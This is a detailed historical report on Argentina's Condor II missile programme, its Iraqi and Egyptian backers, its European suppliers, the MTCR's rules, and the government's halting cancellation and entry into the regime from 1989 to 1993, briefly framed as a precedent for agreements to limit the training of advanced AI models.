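# Argentina's Cancellation of the Condor II Missile and Its Entry into the Missile Technology Control Regime

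## The missile and the export-control regime

The Condor II was a two-stage ballistic missile that the Argentine Air Force developed in the 1980s with Iraqi money, Egyptian help and Western European technology. It was designed to carry a payload of about 500 kg over a range of about 1,000 km, but it never flew as a complete missile. Between 1990 and 1993 Argentina cancelled the programme, handed over the missile's parts and joined the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal arrangement in which supplier states restrict exports of missiles and missile technology. Brazil and South Africa both joined in 1995, but Brazil kept the satellite launch rocket it was building, while South Africa gave up its own. The three cases bear on whether a state might agree not to train the most capable AI models if it could keep the civilian use of AI.

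### From sounding rocket to ballistic missile

Argentina had launched sounding rockets since the 1960s, some of them jointly with NASA and with France. These small rockets carry instruments up through the atmosphere and fall back. One of them, the Rigel, lifted 29 kg to an altitude of 300 km in 1967, far short of a weapon's capability. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, has published a detailed chronology of what followed (NTI, 2010). It relies heavily on press reports and books by Argentine journalists, and some of its entries conflict.

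The armed forces took power in a coup in March 1976, and foreign governments became reluctant to sell them arms. In 1978 a border dispute nearly led to war with Chile. Around this time the head of the Air Force, Omar Graffigna, started the Condor program, and in August 1979 he signed a secret "Satellite Development Plan" that became the plan for the missile. That year a German-Austrian company, BOWAS, began building a plant for solid rocket fuel at Falda del Carmen, near Córdoba. Graffigna also appointed a small commission to study whether the Air Force could build a nuclear warhead for a medium-range missile. After two years its members concluded that the Air Force could not get the enriched uranium or plutonium, and the work turned to conventional warheads.

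The programme's early product was the Condor I, a single-stage, solid-fuel rocket. NTI's separate overview of the programme gives it a range of 150 km with a 400 kg payload. *Missile Programs*, a country page by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), lists the same payload but a range of only 100 km, and classes the Condor I as a sounding rocket. Neither range was enough to reach the Falkland Islands from the mainland.

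Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982 and surrendered to British forces in June. France, which had supplied Argentina's Exocet anti-ship missiles, imposed an embargo that left the country with five of them for the whole war, and the Air Force proved ill-prepared to fight more than 400 miles out over water. About 50 Air Force veterans then spent 70 days in discussion at the service's war college and drew up a ten-year development plan with four ambitious projects, including the Condor II. Work on the smaller Condor I seems to have continued alongside it. According to NTI's overview, the Air Force dropped the Condor I in favour of a missile that could hit the Falklands from Argentine soil, but the chronology records a ground test of the Condor I motor in 1983 and a first launch in 1986.

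Raúl Alfonsín, the civilian president who succeeded the junta in December 1983, learned of the programme from the Air Force at the start of 1984 and let it continue. In April 1985 he signed a secret decree that authorised the contracts with Egypt and approved both Condors as part of the Air Force's "Satellite Plan". The partners paying for the Condor II wanted a missile, but officials kept to the satellite description in public. As late as September 1988, a military source told the Argentine news agency Télam that the aim was to launch satellites.

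### Who paid and who supplied

Iraq, then at war with Iran, was the main source of money. According to NTI's chronology, it agreed to join in 1984 on condition that the new missile fly at least five times as far as the Condor I, far enough to reach Tehran or Tel Aviv. The Iraqis suggested using Egypt as a go-between to avoid American and British attention. Egypt had its own interest in the project because Israel had deployed the Jericho II, a ballistic missile with a range of at least 750 km. In October 1984 an Egyptian delegation acting for Iraq signed an agreement in Buenos Aires for a $3.2 billion project, of which Iraq was to pay a little over three-quarters. Egypt and Iraq would each get 200 of the missiles, which they called the Badr-2000, and plants to make more.

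Argentina contributed the site, the testing, the solid-fuel work and the network of European suppliers it had built for the Condor I. Under the 1985 decree it was to deliver 44 rocket motors to Egypt, plus four for testing. It shipped 12 between 1985 and 1988.

At the centre of the supplier network stood the Consen group, a cluster of companies with headquarters in Zug, Switzerland, and affiliates in half a dozen countries. Consen was nominally independent. In practice it worked out of offices belonging to Messerschmitt-Bölkow-Blohm (MBB), a large West German aerospace firm, and had hired more than ten of MBB's senior missile experts. The journalist Alan Friedman summarised an internal Consen document of June 1987 that listed who was to supply what:

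- MBB: guidance systems and general missile know-how
- SNIA-BPD, an Italian subsidiary of Fiat: rocket motors and solid fuel
- Sagem, of France: inertial navigation, which tracks a missile's position from its own accelerations
- MAN, of West Germany: the vehicles that would carry, raise and launch the missile

MBB disputed its place on such lists. It told the BBC in 1989 that it had pulled out in 1985, once it saw that the programme was military. But it admitted to a feasibility study for the Condor II as late as 1987, and a company source said that one of its subsidiaries had kept working on the warhead. According to NTI's overview, about twenty firms and more than 150 Western European engineers were involved. Argentina could not easily have replaced them or the Iraqi money, and it lost both at the end of the decade.

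### The design, and how much of it existed

NTI's overview and FAS's page both give the Condor II a range of 1,000 km, and NTI's overview also gives a payload of 500 kg. Both figures are design goals. The 1,000 km figure seems to call for some caution, because nobody ever measured the range in flight and Iraq's condition of five times the Condor I's range means a minimum of 750 km.

A two-stage missile drops its lower part when the fuel there runs out, and the upper part carries the warhead on. The sources disagree about which fuel went where. Michael Hardin, a former CIA analyst whose speech of 2000 NTI's chronology summarises, described a solid-fuel first stage and a liquid-fuel second stage, the latter based on an upper stage of Europe's Ariane satellite launcher. The designers later drew up a solid second stage as well. By Hardin's account this added a good deal of cost and time, because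 it called for different technology for separating the stages and for cutting off thrust. (A missile has to stop accelerating at exactly the right moment to hit its target. A liquid engine can close its valves, whereas a solid motor burns until its fuel is gone unless something interrupts it.)

Another entry in the chronology reverses the arrangement, putting the solid-fuel Condor I on top of a new liquid-fuel booster. The entry concerns a 1984 calculation by Miguel Guerrero, an Air Force engineer who later ran Falda del Carmen. The two accounts may describe the project at different dates. Hardin's account is the better guide to the later design, if only because the CIA's review board had cleared his text.

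Hardin also called the Condor II a direct derivative of the Pershing 2, an American missile then stationed in West Germany. A missile engineer familiar with the Argentine programme, interviewed anonymously for the chronology, disagreed and said the two shared only some ideas on guidance and hardware. The Condor II was a mobile missile with a warhead section that separated in flight, and Hardin thought it would have been harder to detect and intercept than the Scud missiles that Iraq actually fired.

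Technicians secretly tested the first Condor II motors early in 1988. The Air Force planned a public launch for that August and invited Alfonsín and the American ambassador, but pressure from the United States and Argentina's own foreign ministry stopped the launch. By the end of the year the project had stalled over problems linking the guidance and control systems. Argentina had made five prototypes by 1990.

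According to one Argentine press report, relayed by FAS, the missile flew 504 km over Patagonia in March 1989. American press reports contradict this, as do Hardin and NTI's overview, which mentions a "dummy" test in 1988 but concludes that the programme ended without a flight test. The Patagonian flight very likely never happened. Argentina's bargaining assets were therefore a factory, a supply of motors, trained engineers and an unproven missile.

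### The rules of the MTCR

The governments whose companies were supplying the Condor II were negotiating rules against such sales during the same years. Seven of them, the G7 (Canada, France, West Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), began talks in 1983 and agreed on the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in April 1987. At their first plenary meeting, in Rome in September 1988, they identified the Condor II as a project of concern. *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Crossroads* (Brockmann, Bromley and Héau, 2022), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, lists the revelations about the missile's Western suppliers among the reasons the MTCR took in so many new members in the early 1990s.

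The MTCR is a political commitment among its members rather than a legally binding treaty, and it has no secretariat or inspectors. Each government applies common Guidelines to a common list of items through its own export laws, and decides for itself whether to grant a licence. The rules concern exports and do not forbid members to build large rockets for their own use, which matters a good deal for the terms that Brazil and South Africa got.

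The list has two parts. Category I holds the most sensitive items: complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg over at least 300 km, their major subsystems (stages, engines, guidance sets, re-entry vehicles) and their production facilities. The MTCR Guidelines prescribe a "strong presumption to deny" exports of these items, whatever the purpose of the sale. A government may approve such an export only rarely, after the buyer's government has given binding assurances, and must take responsibility for ensuring that the item is used as stated. It may never approve the export of production facilities. The January 1993 text, which was current when Argentina joined and is reproduced in Aerospace Corporation (2021), contains the same presumption.

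Category II covers less sensitive and dual-use goods, such as propellants, materials and test equipment, as well as complete rockets that can fly 300 km but carry less than 500 kg. Governments weigh these exports case by case, but the presumption against a sale still applies if they judge that the goods are meant for delivering weapons of mass destruction.

The Condor I, with a payload of 400 kg and a range of 150 km, fell below both the payload and range thresholds. The Condor II, with a payload of 500 kg and a range of 1,000 km, met the payload threshold exactly and exceeded the range threshold more than threefold. The agreement to equip Egypt and Iraq with their own missile plants was the kind of export that the Guidelines prohibit without exception.

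According to the Guidelines, the MTCR is "not designed to impede national space programs" or cooperation between them, as long as such programmes could not contribute to delivery systems for weapons of mass destruction. But a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit has nearly everything a long-range missile needs, so the regime's control list puts space launchers in Category I with missiles of similar performance. A state with a launcher programme could therefore read the Guidelines either as a promise not to impede its programme or as a warning that the programme might be restricted.

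### Joining, and what it brings

A state that wants to join applies through the French foreign ministry, which handles the regime's correspondence. Existing members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an applicant. The regime has no formal list of criteria, but the MTCR's *Membership* page describes what members tend to consider, chiefly whether the applicant would strengthen non-proliferation, whether its commitment looks lasting, and whether it has effective export controls and enforces them. Brockmann and colleagues add that national interests also affect decisions, including bilateral quarrels and trades over unrelated matters. An applicant can therefore do well on every published consideration and still wait for years.

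MTCR membership is a political standing that brings a say in the rules and in who else may join, access to shared intelligence on missile programmes and refused licences, and a reputation as a responsible supplier. According to the MTCR's own answers to common questions, it does not entitle members to technology from one another or oblige them to supply it. *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, a guide that South Africa's foreign ministry (DIRCO) published after the country joined, repeats the principle almost word for word. Membership may still help in practice, because supplier governments take it into account when they judge a licence application, as Brockmann and colleagues note. But a government that gave up a missile in the hope of rocket parts or computers would have needed a separate promise from whoever made them.

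A state can also adhere to the MTCR without becoming a member. Any state can do this by declaring that it follows the regime's export rules, and it needs nobody's permission. It accepts the restrictions but doesn't get a seat, a veto or shared intelligence. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that Israel adheres in this way. In the early 1990s, a public declaration was the only way to adhere. The regime created an official procedure for adherents in 2014, and its list includes only Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia.

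Confusing the two statuses leads to wrong dates. FAS says Argentina joined in 1991, the year its government announced that it wanted to join, but the MTCR's list of members gives 1993. The entry dates below come from that list, except for the exact day South Africa joined, which comes from DIRCO.

| State | Programme | What it gave up | What it kept | Joined the MTCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Condor II ballistic missile | The missile, its parts and its production equipment | Civilian space work, under a new agency, CONAE | 1993 |
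| Brazil | VLS satellite launcher; military missile projects | Military ballistic missile projects | The VLS launcher | 1995 |
| South Africa | Ballistic missile and satellite launcher | Both | Its arms industry, under export controls | 13 September 1995 |

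## How Argentina cancelled the missile, 1989 to 1993

The Argentine government announced the end of the Condor II in April 1990, September 1990 and May 1991, but it was still shipping missile parts abroad in September 1993. For most of that time the Air Force held on to part of the program, first the factory, then the information needed for an inventory, and finally a set of guidance parts that some of its officers had hidden. Much of the detail comes from NTI's chronology and from *La relación Argentina-Estados Unidos en la post-guerra fría*, for which Anabella Busso of the National University of Rosario interviewed officers and foreign ministry officials. The two sources are not fully independent, because the chronology often cites a book Busso wrote on the case, and both draw on many of the same journalists' books. Their agreement is therefore the strongest evidence where Busso checked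 a point with her own sources.

### From a promise to continue to a freeze

Carlos Menem, who succeeded Alfonsín as president in July 1989, initially favored the project. The Air Force tested rockets in La Rioja, his home province, and he had defended the Condor as peaceful during the campaign. Three days before he took office, the Air Force invited him to its base at Chamical to watch the launch of the Alacrán, a smaller test missile. It had tried to win over Alfonsín in a similar way in 1987, with a tour of Falda del Carmen. According to Busso, the launch kept Menem interested for a while, although work on the Condor II had already stopped for lack of money and foreign support.

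On 27 September 1989 President George Bush urged Menem to suspend work on the missile. During the same visit José Juliá, the new head of the Air Force, told Pentagon officials and members of Congress that Argentina had developed only an engine and an airframe, and that work on guidance had stopped months earlier. A Defense Department official told him that Argentina would get no credits or assistance unless the programme ended. Menem then told a press conference at the Organization of American States that he would continue despite US opposition. "We are not developing it for war, we can develop it for peace," he said. In October Juliá also said the project would go on.

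Menem's intentions at this point are unclear. Domingo Cavallo, then his foreign minister, later wrote that Menem had decided to stop the programme earlier that September. By Cavallo's account, the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi had told Menem that he had supported his election campaign in return for a promise to negotiate over exporting the missile. Cavallo published this in 1997, in a book attacking corruption in Menem's government, so his account calls for some caution. According to a US military report of December 1989, Menem had ordered the project dropped in October, but there were many signs to the contrary in November and December. The Air Force may have ignored an order, or Menem may have told different people different things.

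After eight months of American pressure, the defence minister, Humberto Romero, publicly announced on 21 April 1990 that the project was "frozen" because of a political decision and a lack of funds. A few days later, Menem said that construction had stopped "some time ago" for lack of resources, and admitted that he also wanted to avoid a confrontation with the United States and other countries.

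The freeze left the plant, the prototypes and the contracts with foreign partners in place, and American officials did not trust it. When Juliá assured Reginald Bartholomew of the State Department in May that the project had died, Bartholomew replied, "Yes, the project has died many times, but still it continues dying." In an assessment dated 30 June, the CIA warned that Argentine and Egyptian engineers might train at the Iraqi plants, and that their governments could then start production at home with little or no notice.

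NTI's chronology also lists a July 1990 flight in which one stage of the missile travelled more than 160 km from Chamical. The date can't be right as it stands, because the entry cites a news agency report from 21 April. The entry may describe an earlier test or a planned one.

On 20 July 1990, Menem then signed the secret Decree 1373, which dissolved INTESA, the company that the Air Force had formed with two Consen affiliates in 1987. The decree cancelled INTESA's contracts to develop and export missile technology and ordered the technical staff to hand everything over to the national space research commission, CNIE. This went well beyond a freeze, because it broke the legal tie to the foreign partners.

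But CNIE was hardly a neutral custodian. Only serving officers had chaired it since 1973, and its president in 1990 was Miguel Guerrero, the Air Force engineer who had run Falda del Carmen. NTI says the plant itself went to the chief of the general staff of the armed forces, whereas Busso says it went to the Air Force's chief of staff. Busso is probably right, because she confirmed the point with a foreign ministry source, and NTI's chronology elsewhere mistakenly gives the armed forces title to Juliá, who commanded only the Air Force. If so, the decree transferred the plant from a company that the Air Force partly owned to the Air Force itself.

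A CIA report that FAS cites dates the cancellation of the Consen contract to late August 1990, a month after the decree. It adds that Menem forbade moving missile production equipment around the country. The report may describe a further order, or the CIA may have learned late of the secret decree.

### The embassy's warning and the January inspection

Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on 2 August 1990 gave American officials a far more urgent reason to worry about a missile with an Iraqi partner. Romero declared on 7 August that Argentina had never sold weapons to Iraq, and two weeks later Cavallo announced that Argentina would not ship any aerospace technology there. The State Department instructed its ambassador in Buenos Aires, Terence Todman, to press harder, and on 6 September he submitted an unsigned note asking for information about the programme.

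On 12 September Guerrero chaired a meeting between Argentine officials and staff of the US embassy. He began by reviewing relations between the two countries, dwelling on the agreement between CNIE and NASA to launch a joint satellite. The Americans wanted details of the Condor, which he refused to give. Paul Maxwell, the embassy's science counsellor, then said that clearing up the matter was "an unavoidable condition for proceeding with bilateral space cooperation", including the joint satellite. The Americans also asked Argentina to allow a group of US technicians into Falda del Carmen.

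The quotation comes from a book by the journalist Martín Granovsky. Busso confirmed Granovsky's account of the meeting with sources in the Air Force and the foreign ministry, and adds that the embassy officials also made threats about military cooperation.

Later that month Menem announced that the programme had halted. He also secretly ordered the Air Force to stop developing the missile. This order came five months after Romero's announcement, which suggests that the freeze had not been complete. On 1 October he told Bush that the programme was "completely deactivated".

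His ministers then examined what they could legally do with the parts. Air Force officers argued that destroying them would be treason under the military code. The justice minister, León Arslanian, concluded in a memorandum that it would not.

The inspection took place in January 1991. Cavallo had left instructions at the foreign ministry to show the visitors everything, but the Air Force planned the visit in its own way. The Air Force took a dozen US officials to Falda del Carmen, the space laboratory at San Miguel, the military aircraft factory in Córdoba and several launch sites. The officials reportedly saw mobile launchers and the solid-fuel production facilities. The tour did not convince them that the programme had ended. They described their doubts in a secret report, which Todman forwarded to the foreign ministry and the Air Force. Journalists give different dates for the visit,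 but Busso found that they all agree on this outcome.

Guido Di Tella, who had just replaced Cavallo as foreign minister, added to the doubts in February. He reportedly told officials in Washington that his government did not know what the Air Force was doing with the Condor, and that he could not guarantee the missile's parts had been destroyed. Meanwhile, Todman wrote to the new defence minister, Antonio Erman González, asking for something more concrete than an announcement of deactivation.

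### Six weeks of dispute in the cabinet

Todman's letter set off a dispute that lasted 43 days, from 16 April to 28 May 1991. By the second meeting, on 18 April, every minister had accepted that Argentina would deactivate the missile completely. They argued about what to do with the remains. González and Juliá wanted to reuse what they could, while Di Tella and Cavallo, who was now economy minister, wanted to destroy the remains.

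At a meeting on 4 May, Di Tella proposed a compromise in which Argentina would destroy only the parts with no civilian use, work with the United States on an alternative project, and move CNIE from the Air Force to the presidency. González did not flatly refuse, so Di Tella took this as agreement and had the foreign ministry announce that the ministers were unanimous. González replied in his own communiqué that they had discussed only working hypotheses and settled nothing. On 6 May, while the defence ministry was telling reporters that it had not yet decided whether to deactivate the project, Menem declared at a public ceremony that the missile was "totally deactivated". González announced the deactivation on television on 9 May.

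Ernesto Crespo, the former commander of the Air Force and the missile's main champion, said on 10 May that Argentina would become a "banana republic" if it gave up the Condor. Menem told Juliá to punish him, and Juliá put him under house arrest for 30 days. According to the chronology, no other officer publicly rebuked the president over the decision. But the American journalists William Burrows and Robert Windrem write that generals kept a team of US observers out of Falda del Carmen that month, even though Menem had approved their visit.

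Todman told González on 17 May that the United States would prefer the plant to be destroyed. González opposed this, but promised that Argentina would adhere to the MTCR. On 28 May he told the nation the government's decision, which was close to the compromise Di Tella had proposed.

### What Decree 995/91 required

The Government of Argentina's *Decreto Nacional Nº 995/91* (1991), which Menem signed with González, Di Tella and Cavallo, gave the decision legal form. It abolished CNIE and created a new space agency, CONAE, directly under the president. Three of its articles dealt with the missile and with exports.

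Article 4 listed things that CONAE *could* do, including proposing a system of controls on transfers abroad of space equipment and technology, in line with non-proliferation criteria. This is weaker than NTI's summary, which says that the article mandated a national system of export controls. Any such system needed prior approval from a commission of the defence, economy and foreign ministries, and the article set no deadline.

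Under Article 7, CONAE was to receive CNIE's headquarters in Buenos Aires, the plant at Falda del Carmen, the San Miguel laboratory and whatever else the armed forces were using mainly for space activities. The defence ministry had thirty days to survey and inventory these assets. CONAE also inherited CNIE's shares, rights and obligations in a list of companies that included Consen, so far as these were compatible with CONAE's purposes.

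Article 8 required the government to deactivate, dismantle, convert and/or disable every part and component of the Condor II, in all versions and at every stage of development, depending on what peaceful uses they might have. This was to make the cancellation "complete and irreversible". The scientific staff, installations and materials were to go to CONAE.

These requirements seem to conflict. A machine that mixes solid fuel for a civilian rocket can also mix it for a missile, so converting it preserves part of the missile capability. A civilian agency would own the machine, but this would make the cancellation irreversible only to the extent that the agency was independent of the Air Force. The decree left the choice between conversion and destruction to be made item by item. It did not mention foreign inspectors, shipments abroad or the MTCR. González announced separately, on 28 May, that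 Argentina intended to adhere to the regime.

The decree is dated 28 May 1991, and the official gazette published it on 3 June. NTI's chronology lists it twice, once under 28 August, which looks like a mix-up. On that day the government formally announced that it adhered to the MTCR's guidelines and asked to become a member.

The chronology describes the board that ran CONAE, with eleven members under the foreign minister, as part of the 1991 decree. But the decree's article on the board refers to a decree of 1993, so at least its present wording must be a later amendment.

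### The inventory and the export controls

The thirty days for the inventory ran out at the end of June 1991. Juliá ordered his people to abandon Falda del Carmen on 7 July, but the Air Force kept obstructing the inventory into early 1992. Information was so scarce that officials described the programme quite differently. Jorge Sahade, the astronomer who headed CONAE, said on 23 August that no one had talked about destroying anything. Three days later Pentagon officials said that Argentina was still developing the missile.

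At the end of December CONAE completed an investigation of the project, and Di Tella told Menem that the Air Force was unwilling to comply with the dismantling. But the journalists Eduardo Barcelona and Julio Villalonga reported that CONAE's managers had not travelled to the factory, and that nobody in the government knew for certain what had happened to the missiles made there.

On 7 February 1992 González still spoke of the inventory as yet to be done, and he denied any plans to destroy the missile. Four days later, in a secret ceremony, he formally transferred Falda del Carmen to CONAE, more than eight months after the decree had assigned it to the agency. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's fact sheet *Argentina Missile Facilities* describes the Air Force as essentially in control of the project until its termination, and what happened to the inventory supports this.

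The government had less trouble with the export rules, because they did not depend on the Air Force giving anything up. Decree 603 of 9 April 1992 created a national commission to control sensitive and military exports, and adopted the MTCR's list of products and criteria. According to a United Nations document, the commission's members are the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and the economy, and an official from the technical body responsible in each case, which for missile technology is CONAE. The same document shows that the decree covers sales, re-exports and transfers of technology, technical assistance and services as well as equipment. Covering technical assistance was important because much of what Argentina had to offer its partners was know-how.

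An MTCR mission visited Argentina the same month to assess the new controls and reported to the regime's plenary in Oslo. The members did not admit Argentina. In July the French embassy told the foreign ministry that the members approved of Decree 603 and the measures that followed it, and wished to continue the dialogue.

By this point Argentina had declared its adherence, adopted the regime's control list and put the factory under a civilian agency. The most likely reason for the delay is that it still had the missiles. In June 1992 an Argentine newsweekly published details from Barcelona and Villalonga's forthcoming book, including a claim that the Air Force held two nearly complete Condor IIs in a secret arsenal. The defence ministry denied it. The foreign ministry confirmed that two missiles were still "armed" (the word used in the English version that the chronology follows) and that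 it had not been possible to dismantle them. The Spanish word *armado* can also mean "assembled", which is more likely here because the missile had never flown.

In August the first stages of 14 missiles were still in storage at Falda del Carmen, and several guidance systems from French firms were missing. US officials speculated that the Argentines had shipped them to Iraq or that Air Force supporters of the missile were hiding them. The government had no plan for destroying the rockets. Officials were reluctant to blow them up on site, partly because the million inhabitants of nearby Córdoba, a stronghold of the opposition, would have heard the explosions.

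### The first shipment to Spain

The government's solution was to send the missile's parts abroad. According to Busso, it considered shipping them directly to the United States or another MTCR member, but chose Spain because this would annoy the Air Force and the public less. Talks with Spain had begun in April 1992. Spanish space engineers reportedly hoped to use the Condor's solid-fuel and steerable-nozzle technology in a satellite launcher.

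American pressure continued in the meantime. Todman asked Di Tella in October to speed up the dismantling, and in November Bush sent missile experts to Falda del Carmen to check that Argentina intended to complete it. At the end of the month the United States invited Argentina to attend an MTCR meeting in Interlaken, Switzerland.

Argentina shipped 41 containers of missile parts on 10 January 1993, and they arrived at the Spanish port of Rota on 29 January. From there the parts were to go to the United States for destruction. The government invited MTCR members to send representatives to inspect its shipments.

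The sources agree that the cargo included 14 motors but differ on the number of airframes, the missiles' outer structures. NTI's chronology gives 30 in its entry for the ship's departure and 17 in its entry for the arrival. The figure of 30 comes from Busso's later book and a Spanish newspaper report from 7 January, before the ship sailed, and the figure of 17 from press reports in February and March, after the cargo had landed. The lower figure is probably the better count of what reached Spain, but it is unclear whether the other 13 airframes stayed behind or never existed. There is some reason to suspect they never existed, since the number 30 was already circulating in May 1991, when the defence ministry denied a report that Argentina had, or could easily assemble, up to 30 missiles.

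The shipment to Spain was incomplete. In February Todman sent an unofficial note requesting the missile's guidance computers and their software. On 1 March he asked Juliá about missing parts, including an "intelligent warhead" that had never reached Spain. Juliá answered that the project was out of his hands and that the Condor II had never had a computerised guidance system. On 4 March González said that no smart warhead had ever existed, because Argentina had never mastered the technology.

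The United States nonetheless publicly backed Argentina's application to the MTCR on 3 March, a few weeks after signing a memorandum on sales of advanced technology. The *Los Angeles Times*, in *Argentina Abolishes Missile Program With Iraq* (1993), reported that the Americans had offered to sponsor Argentina for membership if it turned over all the sensitive material from the Condor II.

### Condor motors in Iraq

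Some of the hardware was already in Iraq. In August 1993 inspectors from the UN Special Commission, which was dismantling Iraq's banned weapons after the Gulf War, found three plants there identical to those at Falda del Carmen. They also found two rocket motors whose serial numbers matched motors made at Falda del Carmen. They concluded that Iraq's Badr-2000 missile was a "technical derivation" of the Condor II.

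The find was awkward for many Argentine officials. Romero had denied selling weapons to Iraq, González had denied any partnership with Iraq in building the missile, and Crespo had insisted that the Air Force never sold the project to the Iraqis. The defence ministry now confirmed that the two motors came from Falda del Carmen and that Condor "elements" had reached Iraq through Egypt before the Gulf War.

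Oscar Camilión, who had become defence minister in April, conceded less. He said the technology was "fundamentally German" and that Argentina had transferred none of its own to Iraq. He told the *Los Angeles Times* in September that Argentina had exported 14 rocket motors to Egypt, but that he did not know whether Egypt had kept them. He said the plants in Argentina and Iraq seemed identical and belonged to a "parallel project".

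Camilión's defence has some merit, since European companies had supplied much of the technology to all three countries, but it doesn't explain the motors. The matching serial numbers are good evidence that hardware made in Argentina ended up in Iraq, whoever designed it or arranged the final shipment.

The number exported is less certain. Camilión's figure of 14 is two more than NTI's. Argentina also sent 14 motors to Spain in January 1993, so one number may have been mistaken for the other. On either count, the inspectors' two motors leave at least ten of the exports to Egypt unexplained. Decree 995/91 applied to all parts of the missile that existed when Menem signed it, but he had no power to dismantle what was in Egypt or Iraq.

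### The last parts and admission

The missing guidance parts turned up in September 1993. Sources told the *Los Angeles Times* that hard-line Air Force officers had been withholding them, and that the government produced them only after much American insistence. They included two electronic guidance systems, three computers, launching equipment and a tower. Six months earlier, Juliá had told Todman that the missile never had a computerised guidance system. He may have meant that the Condor II had no finished one, which would fit the problems that had stalled the project in 1988. Even so, the Americans seem to have had good reason not to take the Air Force's word for it.

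Sources give different dates for this delivery. The newspaper dates it to mid-September. NTI's chronology includes that shipment but also lists a "final" one on 2 September and another, again with guidance components, on 27 September. The 2 September entry cites a Spanish news agency report whose headline puts the last shipment in October, so the entry probably records an announcement. The two later entries could describe separate shipments.

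Camilión declared that the dismantling was "all finished", but US officials disagreed. Falda del Carmen still had a sophisticated X-ray machine that could inspect the inside of rocket motors, as well as a grinder and a mixer for solid fuel. *La Nación*, a Buenos Aires newspaper, reported that the fuel mixers had come from the United States. The Argentines wanted to store the equipment until they knew whether the factory could be converted to peaceful uses. The Americans insisted that it was on the list of items Argentina had to give up. They were also still waiting for drawings and computer software from the project.

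Article 8 had left this question open two years before. In June Camilión had reportedly promised opposition legislators, who wanted to save the fuel plant, that the government would not destroy Falda del Carmen and would find other work there for its staff. The site could hardly go on making solid-fuel rockets of any kind without the mixer and the grinder, but keeping them would leave Argentina with much of what it needed to make another large motor. It would still lack the foreign suppliers and the money. A foreign official monitoring the process told the *Los Angeles Times* that there might be "a carcass and a few pieces here and there", but that the programme was dead.

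The MTCR's members admitted Argentina in November 1993, two years and three months after it formally asked to join. NTI's chronology records no settlement of the dispute over the X-ray machine and the mixer before that date. Either Argentina gave in during the last few weeks, or the members decided to accept the machines staying where they were.

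## The dispute in Argentina over whether the exchange was worth it

Argentines were arguing about the cancellation well before their country joined the MTCR, and they still were in 1997. Menem's ministers held that the missile cost Argentina more than it could ever bring in. Air Force officers and politicians of the Radical Civic Union, former president Alfonsín's party, held that the government had thrown away years of technical work to please the United States. Despite their slogans, the two camps' views overlapped. González tried to save the factory before he announced the cancellation as defence minister, and the Radical deputies wanted Argentina to join the MTCR.

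### Cavallo's and González's case against the missile

Domingo Cavallo's objection to the missile was mainly economic. He was foreign minister when he and Menem met Bush in September 1989, and he concluded then, according to NTI's chronology, that the missile was endangering economic relations with the United States. Argentina was in a deep economic crisis, and according to Busso's *La relacion bilateral con los Estados Unidos*, the delegation used the same trip to seek American support in its talks with the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the Paris Club of creditor governments. When Cavallo became economy minister, he decided that Argentina could have neither good relations with Washington nor World Bank help with its debt until it ended the programme.

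American representatives at the international lenders voted on Argentina's requests for credit, which the whole economy needed. By 1991 the missile had no foreign funding and no working guidance system, so even a modest risk of losing American votes could outweigh whatever value the project still had.

Cavallo also denied that the Condor II was much of a national achievement. In January 1991 he wrote to Horacio Jaunarena, who had been Alfonsín's defence minister, that it was not an autonomous Argentine development. In his view, Argentina had let foreigners use its territory to do business with Iraq and had taken foreign technology as payment. Alfonsín's government had seen a similar arrangement as a bargain. The 1987 decree that set up INTESA, the Air Force's company with the Consen affiliates, justified the contracts on the ground that Argentina would gain specific technologies through a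 special compensation procedure, without committing its foreign assets (reprinted in Blinder, *Tecnología misilística y sus usos duales*).

Announcing the government's decision on 28 May 1991, González said that the Condor had made Argentina more vulnerable instead of protecting it, had increased instability elsewhere in the world and had compromised the country's prestige. One of the officials whom Blinder interviewed anonymously said the missile would have missed its target by about 500 metres, which is too much without a nuclear warhead. That figure can only be an estimate, since the missile never flew, but a conventionally armed missile that inaccurate would have been of limited use against a runway, while its range was enough to alarm Britain.

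Supporters of the missile thought the alarm it caused was useful. Another of Blinder's interviewees, who had dealt with the Americans about the missile under Alfonsín, insisted that the government wanted to launch satellites, but granted that the British would logically expect to pay more to defend the Falklands. A third said that no country can bargain diplomatically without military strength. Deterrence of this kind doesn't require much accuracy, but it works only if the other side takes the missile seriously. Britain took it seriously enough to oppose it, which was a serious drawback for a country that had to buy the missile's technology from Britain's allies. González seems to have had the stronger argument.

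Some Argentine officials and journalists later suspected that breaking off the project had provoked two terrorist bombings in Buenos Aires, which together killed more than a hundred people. The targets were the Israeli embassy in March 1992 and a Jewish community centre in July 1994. The suspected motive was revenge for Argentina's failure to deliver missile and nuclear technology that it had promised to Iran, Iraq, Libya or Syria. NTI's chronology records the suspicion without endorsing it. The missile part of the theory fits Iran poorly, since Iraq had wanted the Condor II to hit Tehran.

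### Escudé's peripheral realism

Carlos Escudé, a political scientist who advised Di Tella at the foreign ministry, supplied the theory behind this policy. He called it peripheral realism and gave it book form in 1992, a year after Menem's decree, though he had been working towards it since the 1980s. Blinder, in *Realismo Periférico, Ciencia y Tecnología*, traces it to Escudé's doctoral thesis on Britain, the United States and Argentina's decline between 1942 and 1949. Escudé had argued there that American reprisals for Argentina's neutrality in the Second World War did the country lasting economic harm. His later reasoning runs roughly as follows:

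1. States are equal in law but not in practice. A few of them make the rules, most follow the rules, and some rebel without the power to change anything and pay heavily for it.
2. A government's duty is to its citizens, and in a poor country this means economic development above all. Escudé distrusted talk of national dignity or humiliation, because it treats a country as if it were a person and hides which of its people will pay for a proud gesture.
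3. Almost any government is free to defy a great power, so freedom of action is a bad measure of autonomy. The better measure is what defiance costs. A government can *invest* its autonomy in a quarrel that will leave the country richer or stronger, or *consume* it in a quarrel that achieves nothing beyond the display.
4. A great power may punish defiance years later and in an unrelated field, such as credit or trade. A weak state has to count the risk of such penalties as well as the ones it can see.
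5. A weak, dependent state should therefore avoid confronting great powers, except where its people's material welfare is directly at stake.

In *Peripheral Realism Revisited*, Schenoni and Escudé (2016) argued that peripheral realism had correctly predicted how Latin American states behaved while the United States was the only superpower.

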